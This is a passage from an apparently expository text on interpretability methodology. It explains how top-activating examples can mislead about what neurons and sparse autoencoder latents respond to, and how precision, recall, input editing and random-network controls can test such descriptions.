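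In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that stayed consistent across even larger differences in input. They trained their SAE only on text, but its latents also responded to images. One latent for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussions of vulnerabilities and to code that contained them. A pattern that came only from a cluster of similar sentences would be unlikely to carry over like this. The team calls these observations very preliminary.

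Other latents match a concept on one dataset but not on others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for latents of Gemma 2 that distinguish questions the model can answer from questions it can't. When latents that did this well on one dataset were tested on others, their performance varied greatly, and only a few still did well. The researchers selected these latents by accuracy rather than by reading top examples, so the failures can't be due to people seeing patterns that weren't there. The corpus also affects which latents exist. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2024 case in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, didn't carry over to web text.

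Even when a description fits the top examples, the latent may respond to something narrower. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia's label linked to third-person singular verbs. Sentences written to match this label didn't activate the latent, because it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label presumably fitted the examples. Another latent's label mentioned instructions for web development, but that latent responds to the programming language Dart. The paper uses these two cases to promote its own method of writing descriptions, so they don't show how common such errors are.

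*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) suggests that false patterns are fairly common. The researchers generated new texts that people couldn't tell apart from each latent's activating examples. Many latents that had seemed interpretable often failed to respond to the new texts, and this happened more often in sparse autoencoders with more latents. The pattern people recognized in these latents' examples wasn't enough to activate them.

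*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by changing a text's language, script or wording. A person checked the labels of latents that had missed text in a particular script and judged that 92% of the labels described the top-activating examples at least partly. Only one person made these judgments, and "partly" is a generous standard, but the check shows that a label can fit a latent's examples and still be wrong about the same content in another script.

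In these studies, the description is usually related to what the latent responds to, but it is too broad or doesn't hold everywhere. Finding three unrelated patterns for one neuron is a more serious problem. But none of these studies had people compare a latent's top examples from several narrow corpora without knowing which sets were random, so we can't rule out that this more serious problem also occurs in latents.

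Some SAE latents may also be local in the sense of the 2021 taxonomy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that a model can represent a concept as a curved surface, with each latent covering only a small patch. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on Llama 3.1 8B in which some latents responded to years in a certain decade and others to years ending in a certain digit. The top examples for a "1990s" latent would correctly show the 1990s, but a reader could conclude that the model has a separate feature for that decade, when the latent may be only one piece of how it represents years.

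## What the strongest inputs leave out and how to test an interpretation

Even when a unit's strongest inputs show a real pattern, they may reveal little about what the unit usually responds to. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 passages of a corpus. A hundred of them are about volcanoes, with activations from 5 to 10. The other 900 are recipes, court rulings and train timetables, with activations between 1 and 4. The twenty strongest passages are all about volcanoes, so a reader would conclude that the unit detects volcanoes. If a search for the prompt that maximizes the activation succeeded, that prompt would probably be about volcanoes too. Neither method would show what the unit responds to in 90% of the passages that activate it.

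The "for example" neuron of Pythia-12B behaves much like this, since many unrelated prompts also raise its activation to as much as 5. Thompson and colleagues warn that optimized prompts can mislead when a unit's strongest inputs don't represent how it normally functions.

### Whether weak activations matter

A researcher could reply that the strongest activations are the important ones, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) argues for the SAE latents of a small one-layer language model. In such a model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. For deeper models, the paper offers only heuristic reasons to expect the same.

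If the unit's effect is proportional to its activation, an average volcano passage, at 7.5, has three times the effect of an average recipe, at 2.5. But the weaker passages are nine times as common, so they account for three quarters of the unit's total activation. Describing the unit as a volcano detector would then leave out most of its effect on the model.

Weak activations can also be a by-product of how researchers found the unit. One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounts for 98% of the tokens that activate the latent above 5, but only 25% of those that barely activate it. That 25% is nearly 200 times Arabic's share of the training data, so the weak activations still carry information about Arabic.

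One possible reason for the remaining 75% is that the latent's direction is slightly wrong. If it is 15 degrees away from the direction the model uses, an input that extends 10 units along the true direction gives an activation of about 9.7. An unrelated input that extends 10 units along the erroneous part of the latent's direction, perpendicular to the true one, gives about 2.6, unless the autoencoder's threshold removes it. The strongest inputs would then identify the feature correctly, and a description that covered all the weak ones would be worse.

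We can't tell from a list of top examples which of these explanations is right. The researchers also searched the model's 512 neurons for any with Arabic script among their top 20 examples. They found only one neuron, and only one of its 20 examples was Arabic. Yet the direction of the Arabic latent has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. Someone who read only the neurons' top examples would probably have missed that the layer represents Arabic.

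### Sampling across the range

The simplest remedy is to read weaker examples as well. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. An annotator, who was one of the paper's authors but didn't know whether he was judging a latent or a neuron, scored how well each interval fitted one overall hypothesis about the unit. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable, and a 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis.

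The hypotheses fitted stronger activation intervals better than weaker ones, even for latents. The team acknowledges that some latents may still be polysemantic at low activations.

Equal intervals don't give a representative sample. For the invented unit, volcanoes occupy the top six intervals and the other themes occupy the four below, so volcanoes would make up 60% of the examples instead of 10%. A random sample of the passages on which the unit is active would have the right proportions, but it could easily miss a rare theme with very high activations. Researchers need either both kinds of sample or the intervals with a count of the passages in each.

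Range sampling can show that a description is too narrow but not that it is too broad, because every example comes from text on which the unit is active. A reader who describes a unit as detecting natural disasters won't learn from these examples that it doesn't activate on text about earthquakes.

### Misses and false alarms

A description also predicts where a unit will be active, and researchers can check this on new text. The prediction can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, the text fits the description but the unit is silent. In a miss, the unit is active on text that doesn't fit. Two measures keep these errors apart:

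precision = (texts that fit and activate the unit) / (texts that fit)

recall = (texts that fit and activate the unit) / (texts that activate the unit)

If every passage about volcanoes activates the invented unit, the description "volcanoes" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The low recall shows the bias toward extremes, which precision alone would hide.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured both for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, chosen from about 1,700 whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8 on the original simulation test. To find false alarms, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted a description and put each one in a sentence. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the description.

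On average, about a third of the strings that matched a neuron's description didn't activate it (precision 0.64), and half of the strings that did activate it were outside the description (recall 0.50). One neuron described as detecting days of the week responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday.

The original scores could be high despite these errors because each one came from only ten passages, five with the highest activations and five at random. Suppose that a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test reveals the mistake only if "2001" happens to occur in one of the random passages. If a fraction n of all passages contain it, the probability is

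1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

For n = 0.1%, that is about 0.5%. The description would almost always get a perfect score, although its precision is only about 0.5. Across the 300 sampled neurons, the original and new scores had a correlation of −0.1, but a strong correlation was unlikely because every neuron had scored at least 0.8 on the original.

The new test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, so a faint response counts as much as a strong one. For the invented unit, counting only activations above 4.5 would raise the recall of "volcanoes" from 10% to 100%. Reporting precision and recall at several thresholds would be more informative because it would show where a description stops working. Some of the false alarms may also have occurred because a sentence from GPT-3.5 lacked the context that the neuron needs to activate.

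The judgment of whether an activation fits an interpretation can also be wrong. Bricken and colleagues compared a latent for DNA sequences with a simple rule that recognized strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Many of the latent's weaker activations seemed wrong because the rule did not recognize the text as DNA. When they inspected a sample of these disagreements, all but two were DNA that the rule had missed, for instance because of a space between the letters.

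Another test included activations of ordinary strength. Anthropic's Claude read examples from the whole activation range, wrote a description, and used it to predict activations on 60 new passages of nine tokens each. Half the passages came from across the range, so Claude had to distinguish weak activations from strong ones as well as from zero. It did so significantly better for latents than for neurons.

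### A second corpus

After their BERT study, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the reading on different text to test whether a pattern depends on the corpus. This can also happen to expose the bias toward extremes. In a corpus of legal documents that never mention volcanoes, the invented unit's top passages would be court rulings with activations of up to 4. A researcher who compared only the passages would think the two lists contradicted each other, but the activations would show that the second list's passages were too weak to appear in the first.

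The word counts in the BERT study covered all the sentences in each corpus, not only those that activated a neuron most strongly. In the Quora corpus, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose, a trend that a list of top sentences can't show.

If two properties always occur together, researchers have to change the text to separate them.

### Editing one property at a time

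In the earlier example, every German text in the corpus is a legal text, and every legal text is in German. Testing a unit on four short new texts can show whether it responds to German, to law, or only to both together. The table gives invented activations for two units that would have the same top passages in that corpus.

| Text | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| German contract | 8 | 8 |
| German recipe | 7 | 1 |
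| English contract | 1 | 1 |
| English recipe | 0 | 0 |

Unit A mostly responds to German. Unit B responds strongly only to the combination, which researchers can measure as

f(both) − f(German only) − f(law only) + f(neither)

This is 0 for unit A and 6 for unit B. A real test would need many sets of four, because translation also changes the number of tokens and which names are likely to occur.

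Thompson and colleagues ran a limited form of this test when they replaced single tokens in their optimized prompts. If one replacement lowers the activation sharply and another hardly at all, the position matters but more than one token works there. However, they used the gradient to choose the replacements, so the replacements weren't designed to separate two properties. Replacing one token at a time also can't change the language or topic of a whole passage.

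Editing a top example can only show why that example activates the unit. For the invented unit, removing "lava" from a volcano passage doesn't show why recipes also activate it. Researchers would also have to edit passages from the middle of the activation range.

### Comparison with untrained networks

A description can pass all of these tests and still not reflect anything the model has learned. To check this, researchers apply the same method to a network that can't have learned the feature, usually one with the same design but random parameters.

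*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* did this with SAEs for Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the normal models, on untrained models, and on models whose trained parameters they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they randomized everything except the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. As a control, they kept the trained parameters but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, so that the input carried no information about the text.

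For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then used each description to judge whether the latent was active on the marked tokens in a passage. At the largest Pythia size, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control with random embeddings were close to chance. At the smallest sizes, the trained networks scored higher than the random ones.

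The latents themselves were different. The researchers measured how widely a latent's activation was spread over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token t. H is 0 if the latent responds to one token and about 1.39 if it responds equally to four. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer. In the random ones, it was generally lower and didn't rise, so their latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high H isn't enough to show that a latent is abstract, though, since it was also high in the control with random embeddings.

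Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when they shuffled the parameters of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team couldn't interpret them convincingly.

A description of the "span" latent would be correct even though the network had learned nothing. A random network gives each token its own vector and preserves much of the difference between these vectors in later layers, where an SAE can find it. An accurate description is therefore particularly weak evidence of learning when the latent responds to a single token.

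Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues reproduced the effect in a BERT model with random parameters. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some combinations of its activations correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive.

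Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove that result. The harder cases are results that are much better than chance but no better than a random network's. A simple test is to repeat the whole analysis on, say, 99 random networks and count the number, k, that do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is (k + 1)/100. Méloux and colleagues report that, for classifiers trained on a model's activations, testing against random networks removes some false discoveries and greatly shrinks other effects.

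Random units in a trained network are another useful control. The GPT-2 XL study combined 16 neurons with similar descriptions and trained a classifier to predict which strings fitted. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 randomly chosen neurons.

Evidence about a unit's effects can also help, because an SAE learns from activations without information about how later parts of the model use them. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, including where the latent had been only about half as active as in the strongest examples. This is good evidence that the model uses the latent, including its weaker activations.

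### Whether optimization avoids the illusion

Cardoso and colleagues argue that optimized inputs avoid false associations because these inputs cause the activation. This is largely right for associations that come only from the choice of corpus, since a search doesn't depend on whether someone scanned Quora or novels. But if a language model proposes the tokens, the search may still pick up associations from that model.

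The paper they cite on plausible explanations for random networks, by Méloux and colleagues, lists causal methods among those that produce such explanations. Its examples mostly involve changing components inside a network rather than constructing inputs, so they don't directly refute the claim. Still, activation maximization doesn't require a trained network. For the "span" latent, a search would probably find a prompt that contains "span", activates the latent strongly, and has an obvious pattern.

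Optimization also doesn't reduce the bias toward extremes, and it can make it worse. A scan stops at the strongest passage in the corpus, while optimization continues to inputs that activate the unit even more. For the invented unit, it might go from an eruption to a string of volcano names, which is even further from recipes and timetables.

ADAPT's evaluation wouldn't detect this problem, because both its activation ranking and its human ratings used the top dataset examples as the standard. A prompt about volcanoes could rank first and get the highest human rating.

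A search doesn't have to aim for the maximum. To find inputs with an ordinary activation a, it could maximize

−(f(x) − a)²

For a = 2.5, recipes would now score better than volcanoes, but so would a half-finished prompt about volcanoes or random tokens that happen to activate the unit slightly. Very many inputs produce a weak activation, so selecting the ones that matter would depend much more on the prior.

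Thompson and colleagues suggest adapting the diversity term from image research, ideally to find prompts that activate the same unit through different parts of the model. The weaker prompts for the "for example" neuron seem to have come from searches that stopped at poor local optima, so the results of such searches can be worth keeping.

Even a varied set of optimized prompts can't show how often each kind of input occurs. A search might find one prompt about volcanoes and one about recipes, but only natural text can show that the unit responds to recipes three times as often.
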